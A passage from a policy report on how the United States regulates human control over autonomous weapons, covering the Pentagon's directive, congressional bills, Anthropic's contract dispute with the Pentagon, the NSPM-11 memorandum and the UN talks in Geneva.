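None of the announced powers covers approving autonomous weapons or releasing a weapon in combat. According to the planning team's memo, the command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. Despite the command's name, these could include many drones that people steer or whose targets people select. The directive already applies to combatant commands, so a new command would have to follow it from the start.

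The command could still affect human control through the purchasing system. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter in which the planning team promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that competitions, exercises and combat would decide which ones the Pentagon buys in large numbers. This is a sensible way to find drones that work, but senior review has to come before fielding, and a four-star commander whose job is to field systems quickly would have a strong interest in shortening that review.

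The letter also says that regional commanders should be able to choose their own mix of systems. Commanders in the Pacific and Europe might then buy drones with different consent settings, which would make it harder to verify a general statement about what the military allows.

### Who has to agree

There are five ways to reduce human control under these rules. The table ranks them by who has to agree, starting with the easiest on paper.

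| Route | Who has to agree | What it could change | What it could not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rules of engagement | Commanders, within limits set by their superiors | How many targets one consent covers, or for how long | The modes that the weapon's approval allows |
| New joint doctrine | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | What commanders plan for and ask for | The directive |
| Reissued directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | Definitions, exemptions, reviews and the human-judgement standard | Statutes and the law of war |
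| Waiver | One of four senior officials to ask, and the Deputy Secretary to grant it | The senior reviews for a weapon | The duties to test it, review its legality and allow human judgement |
| Senior approval | Three officials before development and three before fielding | Whether a particular weapon may select its own targets | The rest of the directive |

Rules of engagement are orders about when the military may use force and against whom. Governments usually keep them secret, so a change might never become public. The rules can expand what a single human approval covers, but only as far as the weapon's approved modes allow. If a drone always needs an operator to select targets, a commander could let pilots approve attacks on a whole flight of aircraft at once instead of one aircraft at a time, but could not let the drone select its own targets.

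That would change if the Pentagon approved a drone with an area option. The senior officials would decide once, and commanders could then switch the option on and off through rules of engagement, unless the approval came with conditions. A senior approval can therefore move later decisions about human control from Washington to a headquarters in the field.

On paper, fewer officials have to agree to rewrite the directive than to approve a single weapon under it. Kathleen Hicks, then the Deputy Secretary, approved the 2023 version alone, while an autonomous weapon needs agreement from four officials across its two reviews. In practice, many offices comment on a new directive before anyone signs it, and a published change attracts attention that a waiver might not. But a Secretary who found the reviews too slow could rewrite the directive to remove them for every weapon at once.

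The officials who must sign are also less independent than they may appear. The three under secretaries are political appointees who work for the Secretary, and the president can dismiss them. The vice chairman is a military officer but also helps advise the Secretary and the president. Requiring several signatures helps protect against an overconfident programme manager or a hurried contractor, but it offers much less protection if the president and the Secretary both want a weapon to select its own targets.

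### The argument over "appropriate"

The Pentagon presents the directive as evidence of restraint. In *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, officials said the 2023 version reflected a commitment to being "a transparent global leader" in responsible policies on military autonomy and AI.

The practical argument for a flexible standard is that one policy has to cover a gun that defends a ship from a missile seconds away, a missile that locks on after launch, and a drone whose pilot may have a minute to decide. A rule that a person must approve every engagement would forbid defences that the armed forces have used for decades. Officials would then have to write exceptions, which might become as loose as the present standard. The law of war also applies whatever "appropriate" means. An article on The Cove similarly treats the formulas that Australia's military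 partners use as different wordings with the same legal foundation.

Human Rights Watch accepted that the 2023 version showed the department was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. The Arms Control Association thought the revision was apparently meant to make autonomous weapons easier to field, because it clarified how to get one through review. A clear procedure does help a programme manager seeking approval, but it also gives a reviewer specific grounds for refusal, so clarifying the process does not by itself loosen the rules.

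A more serious problem is that it is hard to say what would breach the standard. Suppose a pilot lets his drones attack any hostile aircraft in a patrol area for ten minutes. One official could call this an appropriate level of judgement, because the pilot set the boundaries after studying the traffic. Another could disagree, because nobody looked at the aircraft the drones attacked. Both positions are consistent with the directive. By contrast, a drone that kept attacking after the ten minutes would plainly fail the requirement to stay within the time its operator intended.

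The standard is therefore a weak limit on its own, and the more specific clauses about time, area, controls and testing impose most of the restrictions. An update that kept the phrase about human judgement but cut those clauses could be presented as continuing the existing policy, although it would remove much of what protects the pilot's decision. Critics can find some support in the military's own targeting doctrine, since guidelines that depend on the word "appropriate" are ambiguous.

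The Pentagon could make the standard easier to check without applying one rule to every weapon by specifying in each approval who selects the targets, what that person must know, and how long the selection stays valid. Just Security argues only for sharpening the existing definitions. For loyal wingmen, the definition of a "specific target group" matters most, because it would determine whether four fighters that a pilot approved together are still an approved target after they scatter.

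## Congress, contractors and the courts

The Secretary of Defense can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without approval from outside the executive branch, but he cannot repeal a statute or overrule a court. Congress has so far used its power over autonomous weapons mainly to demand information. One AI company tried to set its own limit by contract, and the Pentagon's response has led to two conflicting court rulings.

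### Duties to report

Congress sets military policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. The last three acts each contain a duty that bears on the directive:

- Under the act for fiscal 2024, the Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain the change.
- The act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, with the first due by 31 December 2025. The negotiated text called for "a comprehensive list", according to DefenseScoop (2024).
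- Under the act for fiscal 2026, the Secretary must tell Congress within 30 days if the Pentagon waives the directive's senior reviews.

None of these duties limits what the Pentagon can do. It could delete the human-judgement requirement from the directive, approve a drone that chooses its own targets and waive the reviews for another. It would still comply with all three acts if it told the committees on time, though the drones might have been in use for a month by then.

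The reports also go to committees, not to the public. If the Pentagon has already revised the directive and kept the new version private, some members of Congress may know what it contains. The Pentagon might not have to notify Congress of a separate classified instruction that did not change the directive's wording. The yearly report covers lethal *autonomous* weapons, so it may also leave out the Air Force's wingmen, which the service calls semi-autonomous.

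A congressional committee that learns of a change can hold hearings or withhold money. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would limit the Air Force Secretary's travel funds until Congress gets a briefing on a laboratory project. A direct ban on spending is much stronger. The temporary budget law that runs until 11 December generally stops the Pentagon from starting new programmes, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and officials cannot satisfy it by sending Congress a letter. Congress has passed no comparable ban on conventional weapons that select their own targets.

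Statutes also depend on the executive obeying them. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration responded to some provisions of the 2026 act by denying that Congress could limit its power, or by refusing to comply. The article argues that Congress cannot legally enforce its requirements and has to rely on appropriations, oversight and impeachment. This is too pessimistic when an unlawful act harms a company or person who can sue, but it is hard to see who could sue over a missing report on autonomous weapons.

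Congress can also question the companies that make the drones, though that has become harder. On 20 November 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged, according to Crowell & Moring. A committee asking a manufacturer where a drone's consent check is located might get a slower or less complete answer.

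### Human judgement in the 2027 bill

Advocates want Congress to do more than require reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that the directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that officials can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

The Senate Armed Services Committee dealt with the second complaint in June 2026, when it put the phrase into its draft of the 2027 act. The draft would also require weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft essentially bans the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement. That would be a real prohibition, though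 "appropriate" is as open to interpretation in the draft as it is in the directive.

The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its action, and that the weapon have a fail-safe that permits manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, which would help investigators determine how much a pilot had decided. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository for failures and near misses.

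A human on the loop would seem to satisfy these rules, so the draft would not turn the Air Force's promise about weapon release into law. The draft would more strictly limit a drone that kept choosing targets after an enemy jammed its link, because nobody could then intervene.

Testing is the draft's weakest point in practice. The draft relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Even if Congress requires a test by statute, the test still needs funding for engineers.

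The committee drew most of its text from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, who want both more military AI and more rules for it. The *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Senator Coons' office lists a duty to "maximize use of AI and autonomous capabilities" alongside a duty to let operators disengage a system by hand. The second duty may not be permanent, since human oversight and a manual override would be required only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026).

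PolicyRisk's *S4707* (2026), a summary of the same bill, describes a way to approve weapons that no human continuously monitors. The Secretary would have to find such a weapon safer than verified alternatives, notify the defence committees and allow 30 days for objections. Unlike the existing duties, this would give Congress notice before the decision took effect. The summary also lists exemptions for interceptors supervised by an operator and for defending deployed drones. The second exemption sounds much like the directive's exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles.

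### Other wordings

The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, from which the committee also took substantial portions. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) defines the phrase to include the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force, "thereby guaranteeing human responsibility when appropriate given system design". The last five words could weaken the definition. If engineers built a drone to fight without a communications link, the Pentagon might argue that the drone's design made human intervention inappropriate.

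Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require designated people to make high-consequence decisions, with documented authority and a practical ability to override the system, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). The word "practical" matters because an overloaded pilot may have the authority to refuse a shot but no time to judge whether it should be taken.

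Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill sets a measurable test, which most of the other bills lack. An AI system used to apply force could not have a higher error rate than trained human operators, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). This would be easier to check than "appropriate judgement". But a system could pass the test and still do more harm than people if every drone repeated the same rare mistake.

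Democrats and a Republican introduced the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in the House in July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes the bill's aim as ensuring that humans make the final decision when the military uses lethal force. Its operative phrase is "human command responsibility", and the rule has exceptions. In ordinary military usage, a commander can be responsible for an attack without having seen the target, so the bill's effect depends on how it defines that phrase.

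Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills fully defines meaningful human control or specifies how much time and information an operator needs. A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the Senate draft a step forward but warns that it might preserve only the appearance of human control unless Congress adds ways to hold people accountable. The criticism is fair, but even vague wording would be harder to remove from a statute than from a directive, because the Secretary would need a vote in both chambers.

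### Whether any of it will pass

The House passed its version of the 2027 act on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate has not passed its version. Democrats blocked it on 14 July to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks, although it contained language that two of their senior members had written.

Leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint version after Thanksgiving, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported. If Congress does not enact it before 3 January 2027, the bills expire. Greenberg Traurig's account of the unresolved differences mentions the proposed robotics command but not the rules on human judgement, so it is unclear whether negotiators will keep those rules.

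The rules have a good chance of returning if they fail this year. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the committee that adopted his text. However, President Trump could veto a later bill, and the Democrats would be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. He would be more reluctant to veto a defence act that also authorises military pay and new weapons than a separate bill on AI, so supporters have a strong reason to keep the rules in the annual act.

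### Anthropic's two conditions

A company can try to limit the use of its product where the law does not. It can write conditions into the contract or build them into the software. Anthropic did both with Claude, its large language model, which the Pentagon was using under a contract worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use any technology it acquires for every lawful purpose. Neither statute nor the directive bans autonomous weapons in general, so "lawful" could include the weapons Anthropic wanted to exclude.

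Negotiations broke down in February 2026. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, which went far beyond choosing another supplier. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead.

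Anthropic sued in California and Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled largely for the company on 27 August. She called the supply chain risk designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that officials had misunderstood how Claude works and had given the company no chance to correct them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products.

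The Washington case concerned a parallel designation under a different law. On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had acknowledged building restrictions into Claude, and the court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work the contract allowed.

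The two rulings are compatible because Lin examined the government's motive, whereas the appeals court considered whether a supplier's restrictions could make its product unreliable. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions. Its decision still lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

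Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reprint of an ABC News report. Her distinction makes practical sense because the Pentagon can reject or plan around a restriction it has read before signing, but not one that a supplier has hidden.

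The appeals ruling matters more than the California one to anyone who sells software for weapons. A drone company that built in a human-approval check against the Air Force's wishes would be doing what the majority objected to, even if it had politely explained its reasons.

### Claude and the wingmen

The dispute was about Claude, a language model. The wingman drones reportedly use Hivemind, Sidekick or Lattice as their mission software, and no public evidence shows Claude flying them or approving their shots. Even if Anthropic had won on every point, an FQ-44's permissions would not have changed.

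Language models have a more plausible role at headquarters, where staff choose targets before any aircraft takes off. Just Security cites a sworn declaration about the war with Iran by the Pentagon's chief AI officer. He said that a government version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, contributed to workflows in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for targeting. Those workflows helped the military strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. A person may have approved each strike, but anyone relying on a list that arrived at that pace would have had little time to question it.

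The dispute could still affect drone makers, because the White House responded with rules that cover AI suppliers in general.

### What NSPM-11 does to a supplier's conditions

President Trump signed those rules in June, in the same memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update its directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Companies also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

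As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. They can terminate for default, meaning the company failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule covers subcontractors. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two White House advisers.

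A supplier might try to preserve human approval in several ways, and the memorandum affects each one differently.

| What the supplier does | Likely effect of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Keeps a remote switch that can turn the software off | Agencies must rule it out |
| Builds in an approval check that the government cannot remove | Agencies must probably rule it out, unless the government has agreed to it |
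| Asks for a contract term against firing without approval | The term alone blocks nothing, but repeatedly insisting on it could cost the company its contracts |
| Builds an approval check that the Air Force ordered | None, because the limit is the government's own |
| Declines to sell | None, because the memorandum does not compel a sale |

The second row depends on an ambiguous sentence in the memorandum, where the words about government approval could apply only to changing a system, or also to blocking and disabling it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* applies them to all three, which would leave room for a restriction that both sides had accepted. Crowell & Moring says the memorandum orders the termination of contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. A cautious company would probably act on this harsher reading, since losing a dispute over the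 wording could mean losing all its defence work.

The ban on unapproved changes also protects human control. The Air Force plans to replace mission software quickly, so a company might otherwise weaken a drone's approval check in an update without telling anyone. Under the memorandum, officials would have to agree to such a change, but the government can still order a contractor to remove the check.

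### What other companies accept

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's fact sheet. With that many suppliers, one company's refusal has little effect on what the military can do. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Either company can still refuse a particular job, but outsiders have fewer public commitments to hold it to.

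Companies that make drones and their software have a commercial interest in weapons, and their executives have expressed different views on full autonomy. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, said in 2024 that American weapons would never be fully autonomous because neither Congress nor anyone else wanted that. Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril, was more open to the idea, asking what moral advantage there was in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank. But Anduril's chief executive had said a year earlier that an operator makes the final decision on a strike by the company's Altius drone.

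These statements describe what executives expect or prefer, and none of them binds the Air Force. Tseng's confidence also rests on a ban that he seemed to take for granted but that Congress has not enacted. If the Air Force asked Shield AI for a mode in which Hivemind chose targets, the company would have to decide whether to build it, knowing that the Air Force could license a competitor's program for the same aircraft.

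### Companies or elected government

One argument against company limits is that voters can hold a president or a senator accountable by removing them, but they can't remove the head of an AI company. A company also may not know the military situation in which its limit will apply. If every supplier had its own rules, one of a pilot's drones might carry out an order that another would reject. The White House also argues that troops must be able to rely on their tools "when it matters most", which is a serious concern if a company can change or disable the software during a war.

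Supporters of company limits reply that companies don't have to sell the government a product for every purpose. A developer may also know better than its customer where the product fails. Jovana Davidovic, who doubts the value of a person's final approval when software has chosen the evidence, told Small Wars Journal that developers' decisions increasingly determine outcomes as systems become more autonomous. If so, developers can reasonably refuse uses they think their software cannot handle.

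The democratic argument is also weaker than it looks because Congress has not set the limit. Until it does, "all lawful uses" means whatever the executive branch permits itself under a directive it can rewrite, and a company that refuses those terms is not overriding a decision by Congress.

The argument for government control is strongest against a remote switch, which could put soldiers at risk without warning. It is much weaker against a condition that a company discloses before anyone signs a contract, because the Pentagon can refuse and buy from someone else, as it did in February. That also makes company limits a poor substitute for a statute. Anthropic kept its condition and lost its place in the Pentagon's systems, but the department's authority to approve autonomous weapons did not change.

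## International law and promises between states

The law of armed conflict binds American forces regardless of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 or the terms of a supplier's contract, and no official can waive it. It has detailed rules on whom armed forces may attack, but no rule that plainly requires a person to make each decision to fire. Governments have debated in Geneva since 2014 whether to add one, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

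### The rules on attacks

Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed it but never ratified it. American governments still accept its core principles as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. These principles matter most for a drone's weapons:

- *Distinction*: armed forces may attack fighters and military objectives, but may not aim at civilians or civilian objects.
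- *Proportionality*: they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage.
- *Precautions in attack*: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and must call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military.

When a wingman drone detects what appears to be a fighter over the open sea, the main legal problem is distinction, because the drone or its pilot has to be sure that the aircraft is an enemy fighter and not an airliner. Over a city, proportionality matters too, since several tonnes of wreckage will fall on whoever is below. The protocol also protects aircrew who have bailed out of an aircraft in distress, so a drone must not treat a parachute as a new target.

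If the same drone attacks a mobile missile launcher on the ground, its software might recognise the launcher reliably but be unable to determine whether the attack is lawful. If the launcher is parked beside a clinic, somebody has to weigh the likely deaths there against the value of destroying the launcher. That value depends on facts the drone's sensors can't detect, such as whether the launcher is about to fire on a friendly base. The answer can also change quickly. A pilot might approve the attack when the street is empty, but the street might be full of people when the missile arrives 20 minutes later.

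Some ground targets are harder still because they are military only while someone is using them in a certain way. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, distinguishes them from objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying passengers. A drone that had learned to recognise the bus could attack it after the soldiers had left and passengers were aboard again.

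### Reviewing a new weapon

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't bind the United States, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews.

Lawyers reviewing a wingman armed with the AIM-120 under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I would need to spend more time on the software that proposes, times or chooses the shot than on the missile, which air forces have used since 1991. They might conclude that the drone may attack aircraft over the sea without a pilot's approval but needs that approval for every target on land. Such a condition would come close to a legal duty to keep a human in the loop. But the state that wants the weapon would set the condition itself, and Article 36 doesn't require it to publish the review.

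It can be hard to say whether a software update requires a new legal review, as it can with the Pentagon's senior reviews. Governments could reach different answers about the same drone.

### Whether the law requires a person to decide

Suppose commanders plan an attack carefully and send a drone that destroys an enemy fighter over an empty sea and harms no civilians. It would be hard to name a rule they had broken, even if the drone's software chose the target.

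At talks in Geneva, Israel's delegate said that the law of armed conflict does not require a human determination for each use of a weapon. He considered existing law sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. His remarks appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript.

The opposing argument is that these duties belong to people. The protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, and a machine can't owe a duty or stand trial. Those people have to weigh the expected harm against the expected advantage, so they must know enough about the attack to do that. Their duty to call it off continues after they give the order, so they may also need some way to act on new information.

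Governments that accept this argument don't usually conclude that a person must approve every shot. In the United Nations transcript, the ICRC says that people need not control the weapon directly, but must control its effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. Denmark said that the law has no explicit rule on human control, but that lawful use of an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement. Norway went further, arguing that a judgement made before the weapon is switched on will sometimes be too early, because the duty of constant care can require people to reassess as circumstances change.

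Singapore objected that this may be impossible, because when an air-defence weapon has only a few seconds to stop an incoming missile, a person can't usefully intervene while it operates. Finland noted that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack, and suggested that an autonomous weapon's own software might be able to abort later than a person could. Norway replied that whenever the law requires a new judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon, but that it wasn't asking for constant control.

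How many judgements the law requires depends largely on what counts as one attack. In the earlier example of a pilot who opens a patrol area for ten minutes, four drones could fire eight missiles. One judgement at the start might satisfy the law if that is a single attack, but if each missile launch is a separate attack, the pilot may have made no judgement about most of them. The protocol defines attacks only as acts of violence against an adversary, which doesn't settle how to count the launches.

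The ICRC's reading is the most convincing because it explains how air-defence guns can be lawful while human judgement is still required. On this reading, the ten-minute consent could be lawful over a closed stretch of sea, where the pilot can predict what the drones will meet, but would be much harder to defend near an airline route. The law therefore strongly supports requiring people to be able to foresee and limit what a drone will do, but only weakly supports requiring them to approve each shot.

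### "Meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the protocol's rule on weapon reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Campaigners use it for control that makes a real difference to an attack, which excludes tapping a screen while knowing nothing about the target. They usually mean that a person understands the weapon, knows enough about the target and its surroundings, has time to act, and can be held responsible for the result. The *Statement on Box V* (2026) by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, describes users' understanding of how a weapon functions as a key component.

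"Meaningful control" has no agreed threshold. One government could accept 20 seconds and a radar track as enough, while another might want live video. Diplomats in Geneva tried to avoid this dispute by using different wording. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a negotiating draft from December, refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had already asked whether people could exercise such control before the weapon selects its target. If the answer is yes, consent could be given before take-off.

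By July 2026 the wording was "human judgement and control". In the last week of talks, the chair reversed it to "control and human judgment", and governments spent much of an afternoon discussing the change.

The order matters because "human" describes both words in the first version but only judgement in the second. Pakistan warned that "control" on its own could include control by a machine. The United Kingdom supported the new order because it saw people as only one part of the controls that keep a weapon within the law. Israel also preferred it, since the old phrase might suggest that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. China wanted to keep the original order but also wanted the text to rule out constant human control.

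A software boundary that stops a wingman drone from firing outside a patrol area is a form of control. Under the new wording, a government could count this towards the requirement, provided that a person had exercised judgement somewhere.

### The text of September 2026

These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate agreements, called protocols, restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding.

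The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted its report by consensus on the final day. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, described the report at a later preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that it contains a definition of these weapons, prohibitions and regulations based on the law of armed conflict, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risk and establish responsibility.

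The Geneva definition could classify a wingman differently than the Pentagon's directive does. On the closing day, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" and not on its designers' purpose. The directive's semi-autonomous category depends on what a weapon's makers intend, so a drone that could choose targets but is set to wait for consent might be semi-autonomous under the directive and still meet the Geneva definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The chair didn't explain whether a disabled mode counts as a capability.

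He was clearer about groups of targets. A "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon falls within the definition if they give it only a category and it determines which objects belong. Like the Pentagon's similar distinction, this does not settle what happens when a formation scatters.

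The practical measures were more contentious. Drafts that week covered limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, human authorisation for changes to the mission, and a way to deactivate the weapon. The chair proposed deleting a reference to limiting the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the deletion, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the reference restored. Norway argued that requiring a new authorisation after a certain number of engagements is a very practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions. For four drones with eight missiles, such a limit would have been one of the few parts of the text that could be expressed as a number.

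Governments also disagreed about whether the measures were duties. The ICRC called them a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon. Israel treated them as tools a state may choose from, and said that the United States and South Korea shared its understanding. Norway described the chair's opening sentence for the list as making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped him reach consensus, but it lets each government keep its own interpretation.

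The final drafts also omitted a paragraph in the December text against manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that a state could not use lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair removed it on 3 September because some governments would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened existing duties. Earlier drafts had also restricted the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. In August, the ICRC asked for that restriction to be restored, together with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

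Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still thought the text was solid enough to become the basis of a treaty. The text is not binding, but it shows that the United States, Russia and China can all accept a document that calls for human judgement, as long as it does not specify how much.

### Two more years

The convention's parties met again from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But the United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

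Early on 21 November, countries at the UN talks settled on two years of work to develop an agreement. The conference replaced the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

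The outcome is better than that of the previous review conference. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that that meeting produced only ten days of further discussion for 2022, after the United States, Russia, India and Israel resisted negotiations. The United States wanted a voluntary code of conduct then, so its preference for non-binding rules has lasted through a change of president. The two-year mandate is still weak evidence that a treaty is coming, because the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

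### Who wants a treaty

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a resolution calling for negotiations. The committee's resolution a year earlier received 156 votes in favour. The full Assembly votes separately on the committee's drafts. It adopted the earlier one on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which affirms that international law, including human rights law, applies to these weapons.

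The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against the 2026 resolution. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained. Although 92 per cent of the states that took part supported negotiations, the United States, Russia and China, which are all developing wingman drones, did not.

Support for a treaty is broad. In September, Brazil called for binding rules on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria did the same for the African countries. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Supporters argue that existing law leaves too much to each government's interpretation, that people must remain responsible for killing, and that cheap autonomous weapons will spread to armed groups and criminals. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep the paragraph on human judgement in particular.

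Among the opponents, Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons, that the weapons could reduce civilian harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Israel also considers existing law sufficient. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, that countries that have acquired the technology don't want to be restricted.

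Governments disagree about what present law requires, which weakens the argument that it is enough. At the Geneva talks, some said a person must be able to reassess an attack in progress, while others said careful planning can suffice. But a treaty that repeated the phrase "control and human judgment" would leave that disagreement unresolved.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might do this, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Such a treaty could be much stricter because opponents could not block it, but it would bind only the states that joined. It might still influence other states by making autonomous attacks harder to defend in public or by discouraging their allies from hosting the weapons.

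### Declarations without a treaty

The United States has favoured non-binding promises. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and published a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including the United Kingdom and Australia, but not China or Russia.

The declaration asks states to review the legality of their weapons, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It doesn't require a person to select a target or approve a shot. A wingman with area consent could comply if its operators were well trained and could switch it off.

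A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, has lost support from the largest military powers. The United States and China both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the next document, in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed the summit's document. The signatories included the United Kingdom, France, Germany and South Korea, but not the United States or China.

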